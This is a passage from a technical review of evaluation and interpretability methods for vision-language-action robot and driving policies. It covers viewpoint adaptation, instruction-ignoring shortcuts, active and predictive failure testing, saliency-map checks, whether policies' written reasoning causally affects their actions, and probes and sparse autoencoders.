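The correction rescales each of the 2,048 numbers in an image token by its own factor, 1 + γ, and adds an offset, β. The same factors and offsets apply to every token, so the method trains only 4,096 parameters, using one demonstration per task in the new visual conditions. Success from new viewpoints rose from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. Adapting 4.7 million parameters inside the encoder gave 90.8 percent, about the same as with a common fine-tuning method that trained 467 million.

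So few parameters could hardly reteach π0.5 its movements. The result is therefore good evidence that the network could already produce the right movements, and that most of the trouble with new viewpoints came from how the features reached the rest of the model. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation in *VersaCamVLA*, which is that VLAs are sensitive to viewpoint mainly because their images come without information about where the camera is.

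But the correction would also restore the performance of a policy that had memorised one movement for each scene. The right movement stays the same when only the camera moves, so such a policy only needs to recognise the scene again. Li and colleagues varied the camera, lighting, textures and image noise, but they didn't move the objects, the change that caused the collapse in LIBERO-PRO.

The collapse doesn't show that the models replay a fixed sequence of actions, either. A policy could head for a remembered place and still use the images to steer the gripper there. The results with a changed starting position suggest that the newer models do this. OVOA-VLA outputs steps relative to the gripper's current position, so if it replayed its usual steps from a new start, the gripper would miss the target by about the distance the start had moved. It succeeded in 88 percent of those episodes,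 so it must have adjusted its movement in most of them.

Both sides could therefore be right about different failures. Older models, and to a lesser degree π0.5, seem to rely on remembered object positions, while a moved camera mostly disturbs features that the policy could otherwise use. A more direct test would be to adapt π0.5 to a new viewpoint and then move the objects. If the gripper still went to the objects' old positions, the adaptation would have restored a memorised response.

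### When a change has no effect

A policy's success rate can stay the same when an input changes either because the policy is robust to the change or because it ignores that input. If someone rewords "put the soup in the basket" as "place the soup can inside the basket", a policy that understands both sentences will succeed, and so will one that always puts the soup in the basket, whatever the instruction is.

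Fei and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewrote the instructions. Success fell by 25 points on average, less than for any other change except new backgrounds, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on the suite that varies the object but fell considerably on the long tasks. The model therefore didn't need the instruction on the object suite, presumably because the scene already revealed the task, but it might still have followed an instruction that called for something else.

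To check this, Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success criterion to match. Success fell almost to zero. A model that understood the request but couldn't grasp the sauce would have scored equally badly, but the rollouts showed that this model still tended to go for the original object. Together, the tests suggest that it had largely ignored the words, which barely raises the training loss if each scene nearly always comes with the same instruction.

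Zhou and colleagues similarly report that strings of random letters left the movement almost unchanged. Their paper is inconsistent about rewording. The introduction describes severe sensitivity to even minimal paraphrases, while the discussion of results describes apparent stability, which they attribute to overfitting.

Recording which object the gripper approaches first makes the comparison clearer. If the gripper goes to the soup in 48 of 50 runs when the instruction names the soup, and still goes to the soup in 47 of 50 when the instruction names the sauce, the name has almost no effect. The test should use objects that the policy can pick up when they are its usual target, because otherwise a failure could come from the grasp.

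The same caution applies to other inputs. Cui and colleagues added errors to the arm position reported to each policy, and average success stayed at 93 percent. To rule out that the errors were too small to matter, they added the same kind of noise to the position estimate that the motor controller uses. With an error of 2 centimetres, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one suite fell from 96 to 47 percent. When they completely corrupted the position reported to the policy, it did as well as before. The policy apparently located the arm in the images and made little use of the reported position.

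### Choosing tests when there are too many combinations

Real scenes usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Seven features with five settings each give 78,125 combinations, far too many to test on a robot. If the effects of separate changes were independent, testers could measure each change alone and multiply the results. For example, if a policy kept 80 percent of its original successes under one change and 70 percent under another, it would keep 56 percent under both.

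When Fei and colleagues combined two changes in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than multiplying its success rates under each change would predict. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that the loss from combined changes is roughly the sum of the losses from each. This also implies a lower result than multiplying does. For example, adding a 20-point loss to a 30-point loss leaves 50 percent, while multiplying 80 percent by 70 percent gives 56 percent. Liao and colleagues measured partial progress rather than success, so the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a tester who has measured only single changes would do better to add the losses than to multiply the rates.

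The tester can get a fuller picture by using earlier results to choose the next trial. Liao and colleagues tried this with π0 on three tasks, such as picking up a blue block. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the height of the table and the position of the main camera. For comparison, they first ran all 2,331 feasible combinations on a real robot, at about a minute each.

Their method fits a surrogate, a small statistical model that predicts the score for every combination and how uncertain each prediction is. It begins with 30 random trials. After that, it repeatedly picks a combination that should be especially informative, runs the trial and updates the surrogate. One of the surrogates they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar combinations x and x′ lead to similar scores, with a similarity of

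$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here σ² is the overall variance of the scores, and ℓᵢ is how far feature i has to change before an old result is of little use in predicting a new one. The program estimates ℓᵢ from the trials. If ℓ for position is 0.2 of the table's width, a result from 0.1 of the width away counts as similar (e^−0.25, or 78 percent of the maximum), while one from half the width away has almost no similarity. The simplest rule for choosing the next trial is to pick the combination with the most uncertain prediction. The best results came from an ensemble of neural networks and a rule that favours combinations on which the networks disagree.

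With a budget of 100 trials, active selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach random testing's best accuracy. Liao and colleagues calculated this saving from the 2,331 recorded results, without running the selected trials again. They also found random testing to be a strong baseline. A laboratory that tests only a few features may not gain enough from active selection to justify the extra work. Because active selection seeks out uncertain cases, the plain average of the selected trials can be misleading. The tester should instead average the surrogate's predictions over all combinations.

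π0 handled new object positions worst, a new camera position slightly better, and a new table height best. But the new table height was only an inch from two heights used in training, while the new object positions were about 6 inches from the trained areas and the new camera position was about 2.5 feet from the trained ones. The ranking might change with a different table.

### Predicting failures from edited images

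With active selection, someone still has to set up every trial. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to predict which changes will cause failures before anyone tests them on a real robot. An image generator edits each of about 100 photographs of ordinary starting scenes according to an instruction such as "add a person close to the table", and a vision-language model discards edits that don't match the instruction.

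The system then feeds the edited images to the policy and compares its activations with those for ordinary images. For each edited image o, it computes a score s(o), the average distance to the most similar ordinary images. An image counts as unusual if its score is above a threshold τ. For a change f with a set of edited images S_f, the predicted success rate is

$$\hat R_f = 1 - \frac{\text{number of images in } S_f \text{ with } s(o) > \tau}{\text{number of images in } S_f}$$

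The threshold τ is based on the policy's ordinary success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65 percent of the time, τ is set so that about 35 percent of ordinary images are above it and count as unusual. If 90 percent of the images with a different table height are above τ, the method predicts 10 percent success. The method assumes that the share of unusual images tracks the share of failures, though the policy can succeed on an unusual image.

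Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with two grasping policies and twelve changes. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The system correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success far more. Its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, so the method is more useful for deciding what to test first than for estimating a success rate.

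They also recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. After further training, one policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also improved two- to fivefold under lighting and background colours that the new recordings didn't include. They didn't compare these results with training on recordings from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the gain may simply come from more varied data.

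The system can't find failures caused by something an image doesn't show, such as a can being heavier than it looks. Its edits may also leave the old shadows in place when they change the lighting, or add an object that doesn't match between the overhead and wrist camera views. Majumdar and colleagues used only the first image of each episode, so their predictions miss problems that arise once the arm is moving.

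All these tests make changes that could occur in ordinary use. Adversarial testing instead searches for inputs that make a policy fail, such as a deliberately altered image or a misleading instruction. Finding one shows that the policy can fail, but not how often that failure would happen by accident, and a search that finds none may have missed some.

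## Saliency maps and the policy's stated reasons

Perturbation tests need many runs, and the tester has to guess which feature to change. Two kinds of explanation need only one run: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the camera image that supposedly influenced the action, and the reasons that some policies write out before they move. Both can look convincing and still be wrong, so they need testing too.

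### Three kinds of saliency map

A gradient map shows how much the output f, such as a steering angle, would change if each pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) gives the simplest case, a function of two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the weights. If w₁ is 0.8 and w₂ is 0.1, the first input looks eight times as important as the second. But the gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a policy already brakes fully for a red light, making the light slightly redder has no effect, so the saliency map is dark there even though removing the light would make the car drive on.

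An attention map shows where a transformer's tokens take in information from. Seong and Shim make one for MoNet, their network for a small car, which divides the camera image into a grid of 6 by 6 patches. The entry A_ij is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j, and the map averages these shares over all 36 patches:

$$\bar A_j = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{i=1}^{36} A_{ij}$$

A patch with an average attention of 0.10 gets more than three times the even share of 1/36. However, the formula leaves out what the network does with the information it takes from a patch, so a patch can receive a lot of attention and have no effect on the steering.

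An occlusion map measures how much each part of a camera image affects the policy's action. The tester covers one patch at a time with a grey square and records how much the policy's output changes. If covering the basket shifts the gripper's path by 4 centimetres and covering the milk shifts it by 2 millimetres, the basket matters more. But the policy was not trained on images with grey squares, so the output may change because of the square itself, not because the object is hidden. With two cameras, covering an object in one image may also change nothing, because the other image still shows it.

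NVIDIA's PilotNet, which steers a car from images of the road, was one of the early driving networks studied with saliency maps. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) found that lane markings, road edges and other cars influenced its steering most, along with bushes along the edge of the road. An engineer would hardly have thought to program a response to bushes, so saliency maps can suggest hypotheses that nobody had considered.

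*VisualBackProp* (2016) introduced an NVIDIA method that builds a saliency map from the network's convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the image. *Deep Steering* (2017) gives the main steps. The program averages the channels of each layer into one map, enlarges the deepest map to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the first layer. A region stays bright only if it is active in every layer. As the network trained on recorded drives, these maps gradually came to highlight lane markings. But the method doesn't use the later layers, which turn image features into a steering angle. Filling those layers with random numbers would make the car swerve but leave the map unchanged.

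### Checking that a map depends on the network

Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a general check. The engineer makes a map, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and makes the map again. A map that barely changes can't explain what the network learned, because everything it learned is in its weights. In a second version, the engineer compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

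The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* names two popular methods that fail the randomisation test, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, both of which alter the gradient to get cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, does better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between integrated gradients maps from the original and randomised models fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised.

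The result also depends on the images. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network's map may outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and guided backpropagation then passed. A pass doesn't prove a map is correct either, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

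The check matters for VLAs because some maps don't depend on every part of the policy. In π0.5, the image tokens never attend to the action tokens, so a map of the attention among image tokens would look the same if the action expert's weights were random. *WorldGuide* (2026) avoids this by mapping the attention from action tokens to image tokens. Its maps highlight the objects in the task, which it cites as evidence of "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Establishing that immunity would require adding clutter to the scene and counting successes.

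*Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) uses saliency maps to compare ways of condensing image features, and finds that some produce tighter maps around the object and gripper. A tight map isn't evidence against a shortcut, though, because a policy that finds the cup by looking at the bowl beside it could produce a tight map centred on the bowl.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measure how important each input is by interfering with it during a rollout. They divide a successful run into phases, alter the images, the arm's reported position or the instruction in each phase, and track the effects through the rest of the run. With OpenVLA-OFT, the most important input changed between phases in 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, which a single average per task would hide. This closed-loop method also identified the information a task needed more faithfully than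 a static test of the predicted actions.

### Policies that write before they act

Embodied chain-of-thought trains a policy to generate reasoning steps in text and then actions based on them. In the work that introduced it, experimenters used human feedback to rewrite the text once per rollout, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 percent, as *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also generates text between actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models write one sentence, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps", and an action expert then generates the car's path.

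If o is what the policy observes, z the text and a the action, such a policy has the form

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The observation o appears in the last factor too, so the network can compute the action from the images and ignore the text.

Suppose a car's policy outputs "stopping for the pedestrian" and the car stops. The text is plausible if a pedestrian gives the car a reason to stop, and it agrees with the action because the car stopped. It causes the action only if a different text would have led to a different movement. If the car was going to stop for a red light anyway, the text could still be plausible and agree with the action, but it didn't cause the stop.

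How well a policy's text agrees with its actions is a poor guide to whether the text influences them. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the text of ORION, a driving VLA, agreed best with its actions but had no causal role in them. Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less well but had a strong effect on its actions.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's planned path matches the direction it states. Alpamayo 1.5 stated left or right in 155 scenes, and its planned path ended on that side in 71 of them, about what chance would give. For AutoVLA, the figure was 187 of 202 on a different dataset. Part of Alpamayo's mismatch may come from the measurement, because a car that edges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right.

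### Changing the text in driving models

To test whether the text causes the action, the experimenter keeps the images fixed, edits the text and sees whether the action changes as the new text implies. Manalu and colleagues also ran a control, because a network may react to any change of wording. For each scene s they subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T(s) = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

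D is the average distance between two planned paths. The three paths follow from the edited text (a_T), the model's own text (a_self) and the paraphrase (a_para). If a false sentence moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres. The table gives the average effects in metres, with the shift from blanking the cameras for comparison:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
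|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION (on another dataset) | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than making it false. Replacing AutoVLA's text with meaningless filler of the same length also moved its path by 0.44 metres, so having something in that place seems to matter more than the content. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence moved the path hardly more than rewording it did, but a false decision moved the path considerably. The images apparently give the network enough information to plan its path, but text that contradicts them still changes the path.

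Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because changing the text's meaning has much less effect than blanking the cameras. Even the largest effect, from rewriting the decision for Alpamayo 1.5, is only about a fifth as large. That comparison is debatable because small shifts in the path can matter. Edging past a parked truck, for example, may take less than a metre of sideways movement. A more serious limit is that these distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

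In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the direction for braking. Without changing the driving model's weights, they trained a separate program to predict, while Alpamayo 1.5 was still writing, whether the finished text would be correct, and to favour words that made this more likely. The share of correct texts, as judged by a vision-language model, rose from 75.9 to 90.0 percent.

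On 300 difficult simulated clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing after such statements nearly tripled. Collisions fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent of clips. Over all 888 clips, the fall in collisions wasn't significant. The text clearly affects how this model drives, but the collisions may have fallen because the car braked more, whether or not the stated reasons were right. Adding the same number of braking statements at random would test whether the reasons had to be right.

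Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path. They tested this on only one scene, so it is weaker evidence than the average over hundreds of scenes.

Reasoning text may also influence a decision stated in words more strongly than a planned path. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing only the reasoning text cut a model's score for navigation decisions from 72.1 to 11.8 percent. On a separate path-planning task, the same kind of replacement raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

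### Two results for one robot arm policy

Two groups tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes new text before every chunk of ten actions, and reached different conclusions. Trinh and colleagues used a LIBERO suite in which all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't reveal the task. They replaced object names in the instruction, the policy's text or both. "Turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition had 600 simulated episodes:

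| Instruction | Text before acting | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The policy's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last condition, the text was the only input that still named the right goal. Success rose from 11.5 to 59.3 percent, with gains on all ten tasks, so the text must influence the movement. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below. The wrong instruction apparently still influenced the policy strongly, though the conflict between the instruction and the text may also have lowered success. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of adding the right text from that of removing the wrong text. Separating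 them would require a run with the wrong instruction and no text.

Karnik and colleagues left the instruction unchanged and improved the text. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3 to 90.2 percent, but the success rate over 1,509 LIBERO-Plus episodes went from 78.9 to 78.3 percent. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

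In a further test of 100 episodes, the policy succeeded in 86 percent with its own text, 89 percent with correct text, 90 percent with gibberish and 91 percent with no text. None of these differences was significant. When the policy's own text included an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved accordingly during the next chunk in only 9 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 15 percent, and hardly moved in the rest. The arm may need several chunks to reach an object before it can grasp it, so a lack of finger movement doesn't always mean the policy ignored the text.

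The two results are compatible if DeepThinkVLA relies on its text mainly when the other inputs don't determine the task. Trinh and colleagues' earlier runs support this. Naming the wrong object in the text lowered success by 19 points on the suite where only language determines the goal, but by 3 to 6 points on the other three. To find out whether people can correct a robot through its text, an engineer should therefore test it where the instruction and the text disagree.

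### When reasoning helps without explaining

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires the images to affect the action only through the text. If an experimenter replaces the whole text with z′, this means

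$$p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z'),\, o) = p(a \mid z')$$

where "do" marks a change the experimenter makes. A useful driving policy could hardly meet this definition, because "turn right" doesn't contain the exact curve of the road. Testing whether the action changes as the text implies is a weaker but more practical standard.

*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a driving model that writes out its intended manoeuvres, assesses their safety in text and revises them. The paper reports up to 17.6 percent better trajectory accuracy and a 20.5 percent improvement in safety metrics. These gains are evidence that reasoning can help, but they don't show that the text explains the model's actions. Training a network to write about the scene could improve its image features even if the text doesn't affect what the network does.

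*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that driving models learned to plan from written prior information in the prompt, and that their reasoning was a "plausible but non-causal byproduct". When given false prior information, GPT-4o still described the scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false information. The conclusion doesn't hold for every model, because editing the reasoning text of Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA did change their behaviour.

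Foutter and colleagues tried to make a policy's reasoning more faithful by rewarding faithfulness in training. A second model, Pinocchio, ran five checks, including whether the text matched the image and whether the path matched the text. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of the policy's responses passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 percent for a model trained only to reduce path error. The policy's average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. The researchers acknowledge that a policy could pass every check and still compute its action without using the text.

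They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's text and path both responded appropriately in 7.6 percent of them, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. With one response per scene, that is about five scenes against three, far too few to show that one model is better.

Another option is to enforce agreement while the robot runs. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a method that compares several candidate actions with the policy's written plan and selects one that follows it. The plan then affects the movement, because a different plan can lead to a different choice. This works only if at least one candidate fits the plan. When the plan is wrong, the method also makes the robot carry out the mistake more reliably.

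## What the network represents: probes and sparse autoencoders

The network's activations contain the information it has computed about the scene, which saliency maps and the policy's written reasons do not show. This information is hard to read because each layer of OpenVLA produces 4,096 unlabelled numbers for every token, so a researcher cannot simply look up the distance to the can. With a probe, the researcher searches these numbers for one quantity chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites them as a sum of a few active features, and the researcher then has to find out what each feature means.

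### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the gripper is holding the can, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the activation vector, w and b are weights that the researcher fits to labelled recordings, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The policy itself doesn't change. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a larger network could work out the answer by itself, and its success wouldn't show that the policy had done so.

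*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read object positions and actions from OpenVLA's activations, with accuracy above 90 percent in most layers. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations also contain the change from one state to a later one. If they do, OpenVLA may have an internal model of how its actions affect the scene. A simpler explanation is that the activations have to encode the next action, which largely determines how the scene will change.

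A probe's accuracy means little without controls. With 4,096 weights and an offset, a probe can normally fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 vectors. It therefore has to be tested on whole episodes that it was not trained on. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so splitting the frames at random would put near-copies of the training frames in the test set.

Another control, like the randomisation check for saliency maps, is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the policy with random weights. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, did this for π0.5 on a real arm that puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" frame scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" frame, so 0.5 is guessing. In the action expert, the median AUROC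 was at least 0.997 with trained weights and 0.51 with random ones. In the vision-language model, it was 0.998 with trained weights and still 0.87 with random ones, because the untrained model receives the same images and joint readings, and random weights scramble this information without erasing it. A probe score of 0.87 on the trained vision-language model would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned anything.

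Even information that passes both controls may go unused. When Cui and colleagues corrupted the arm position that OpenVLA-OFT receives, the policy performed as well as before. A probe could presumably read that position from the activations, because it is one of the network's inputs. To find out whether a policy uses a quantity, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the robot behaves differently. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use linear probes both to read features and to calculate small changes to the activations that steer the robot.

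### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so unlike a probe, it can find quantities that nobody thought to look for. The method assumes superposition, meaning that a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities. The SAE learns more features than the layer has numbers, each a direction in activation space, and describes every activation vector with only a few of them.

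The encoder computes how active each feature i is for an activation vector x. The decoder then adds up the features' directions uᵢ in those amounts to rebuild the vector:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \gamma_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows a feature to be completely off, and γᵢ is a learned scale. Each direction uᵢ has length 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

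$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. Suppose three features with values 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5 rebuild a vector exactly. The activity penalty is then 2.5λ. Switching off the weakest feature while leaving the others unchanged reduces this penalty by 0.5λ but adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the squared error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.5. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer features on.

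Ahmed and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of OpenVLA. About fifty features are active for each token, and together they explain about four fifths of the variance in the layer's activations. Swann and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, for example 100 out of 2,048 in the vision-language part of π0.5.

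An SAE can reconstruct a layer's activations accurately and still lose information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the policy ran. In the middle of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9 percent of the variance, yet success on LIBERO fell from 68 percent to zero. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95 percent of rollouts, whichever layer they replaced. Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA fails because it chooses each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can change the choice, and these changes add up in closed loop. Grant and colleagues found that an SAE also has to process each token separately for the policy to keep working.

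### Giving features names

The usual way to name a feature is to look at the moments when it is most active and describe what they have in common. Swann and colleagues did this with recordings of robot episodes. One feature of π0.5 is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp, and another is active while the robot carries the object to its destination. They found an interpretation for 95 of 120 randomly chosen features. But a person who looks for a pattern in ten video clips will often find one, so the name may not fit other clips in which the feature is active.

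Ahmed and colleagues replace the person with a fixed rule, in a method they call MIND. Before looking at any features, they write a list of concepts. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true. For every feature and concept, they compute two shares:

- Precision is the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true.
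- Recall is the share of the cases where the concept is true in which the feature fires.

If a feature fires 200 times, 184 of them just before the gripper closes, its precision for "gripper closing next" is 92 percent. If the gripper was about to close in 1,000 cases overall, the feature's recall is 18 percent. A feature can be named after a concept if its precision is at least 90 percent, its recall is at least 5 percent and it has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall is used. The name counts only if the feature meets the same limits on held-out episodes, where its firings must also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one.

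In OpenVLA, the names of 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features still fit when tested from new starting positions. No single neuron, random direction or feature of an untrained copy passed this test. The names are fairly stable, since two sparse autoencoders trained from different random initializations shared 81 to 83 percent of their named features.

A made-up example in the paper shows how to read the result. The robot has to pick up a black bowl, and the arm is still on its way down. The SAE has only six features:

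| Feature | Activity |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The policy is about to close the gripper although the feature "gripper near the bowl" is off. Someone watching the gripper close on air couldn't tell whether the policy had misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If it had misjudged the position, the feature should have come on even though the gripper wasn't near the bowl. Because the feature is off, MIND reports that the policy decided to close too early.

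This reading depends heavily on the feature that is off. The rule accepts features with a recall of only 5 percent, which are off in 95 percent of the cases where their concept is true. A feature being off is good evidence that its concept is false only if its recall is high, so an engineer should check the recall before trusting such a diagnosis.

### Are most features memorised?

Swann and colleagues conclude that the large majority of features in π0.5 and OpenVLA are memorised. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across a diverse set of episodes. A memorised feature responds to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets, trained a simple classifier on them and applied it to the rest:

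| Policy | General features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 trained on LIBERO | 188 of 7,175 | 2.6% |
| π0.5 trained on DROID, recorded with real robots in many places | 719 of 6,649 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA trained on LIBERO | 42 of 9,389 | 0.4% |

For LIBERO, the classifier computes

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar{o} + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar{a} - 0.36\,\bar{\ell})$$

where ō is how many times the feature comes on per episode in which it is active, c is the share of episodes in which it is active, ā is its average peak strength and ℓ̄ is the share of the episode for which it typically stays on. One feature comes on at the start of 73 percent of episodes, whatever the scene or task, apparently because the arm is in its home position. It comes on once, with a strength of 0.037 and a relative duration of 0.127, so its probability of being general is 27 percent and the classifier calls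 it memorised. Even if it came on in every episode, the figure would be only 37 percent. The formula therefore tends to reject features for anything that happens once per episode. Swann and colleagues use this feature as an example of why they probably undercount general ones.

The paper considers the comparison between datasets more meaningful than the absolute shares, and it attributes DROID's higher share to the dataset's greater variety. That explanation is plausible, but DROID has its own classifier with different weights, so part of the difference may come from how the share is measured.

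Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low shares result from the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the SAE, which mixes the image, the instruction and the robot's state. They also named features by hand. But the two groups also mean different things by a feature that generalises:

| | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
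| Input to the SAE | Average over all tokens in a frame | Each token separately |
| What a feature has to do | Come on repeatedly and in many episodes | Fire almost only when one listed concept is true |
| Evidence required | A high score from the classifier | The same name on at least five held-out episodes |
| A feature that works in only one scene | Memorised | Can pass |

The last row matters because all ten tasks in LIBERO's spatial suite share one scene, and so do the tasks in its object suite. Ahmed and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each OpenVLA suite. A feature from either of these suites could pass their test from new starting positions, and even on a new task, while depending on that suite's one scene.

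MIND doesn't find a larger share of general features in OpenVLA either. At most 59 of an SAE's 16,384 features (0.4 percent) kept a name in episodes with new starting positions. The others aren't necessarily memorised, since the naming rule can only find concepts on its list. So MIND shows that some features keep their meaning in new episodes, as Swann and colleagues also believe, but not that most do.

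No one has tested whether averaging over tokens hides general features. Ahmed and colleagues don't report applying their own naming rule to an SAE trained on averaged tokens. Swann and colleagues tried keeping the text tokens separate, with one vector per camera image, and found the features promising but generally less interpretable. Settling this would require applying both definitions to the same features, preferably in scenes with a new background and objects in new places.

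The choice of definition also affects comparisons between types of policy. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses SAEs to compare VLAs with world-action models, which predict future images as well as actions. It sorts the features using the four measures from Swann and colleagues, three more measures, and another classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. If one type of policy has more features that activate only once per episode, it could look less general for that reason alone.

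### Finding features through events

Jin and colleagues start from what the robot does and then look for features that respond to it. Their program reduces the gripper's path to the fewest points that can be joined by straight lines while staying within a set distance of the real path. These points tend to mark moments such as the end of an approach or the start of a lift. The program then groups points from different rollouts of the same task by camera image, robot state and progress through the task, and discards groups that appear in fewer than half of the rollouts.

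Each remaining group is an event, and the program scores every feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls around that event. This gives a short list of features to test, and nobody has to watch hours of video to find them. The method misses events that don't affect the gripper's path, such as a can slipping between the fingers.

To test a feature, they scale its activity z by a factor α while the robot is running and add only the resulting change to the activation vector h:

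$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z\,d$$

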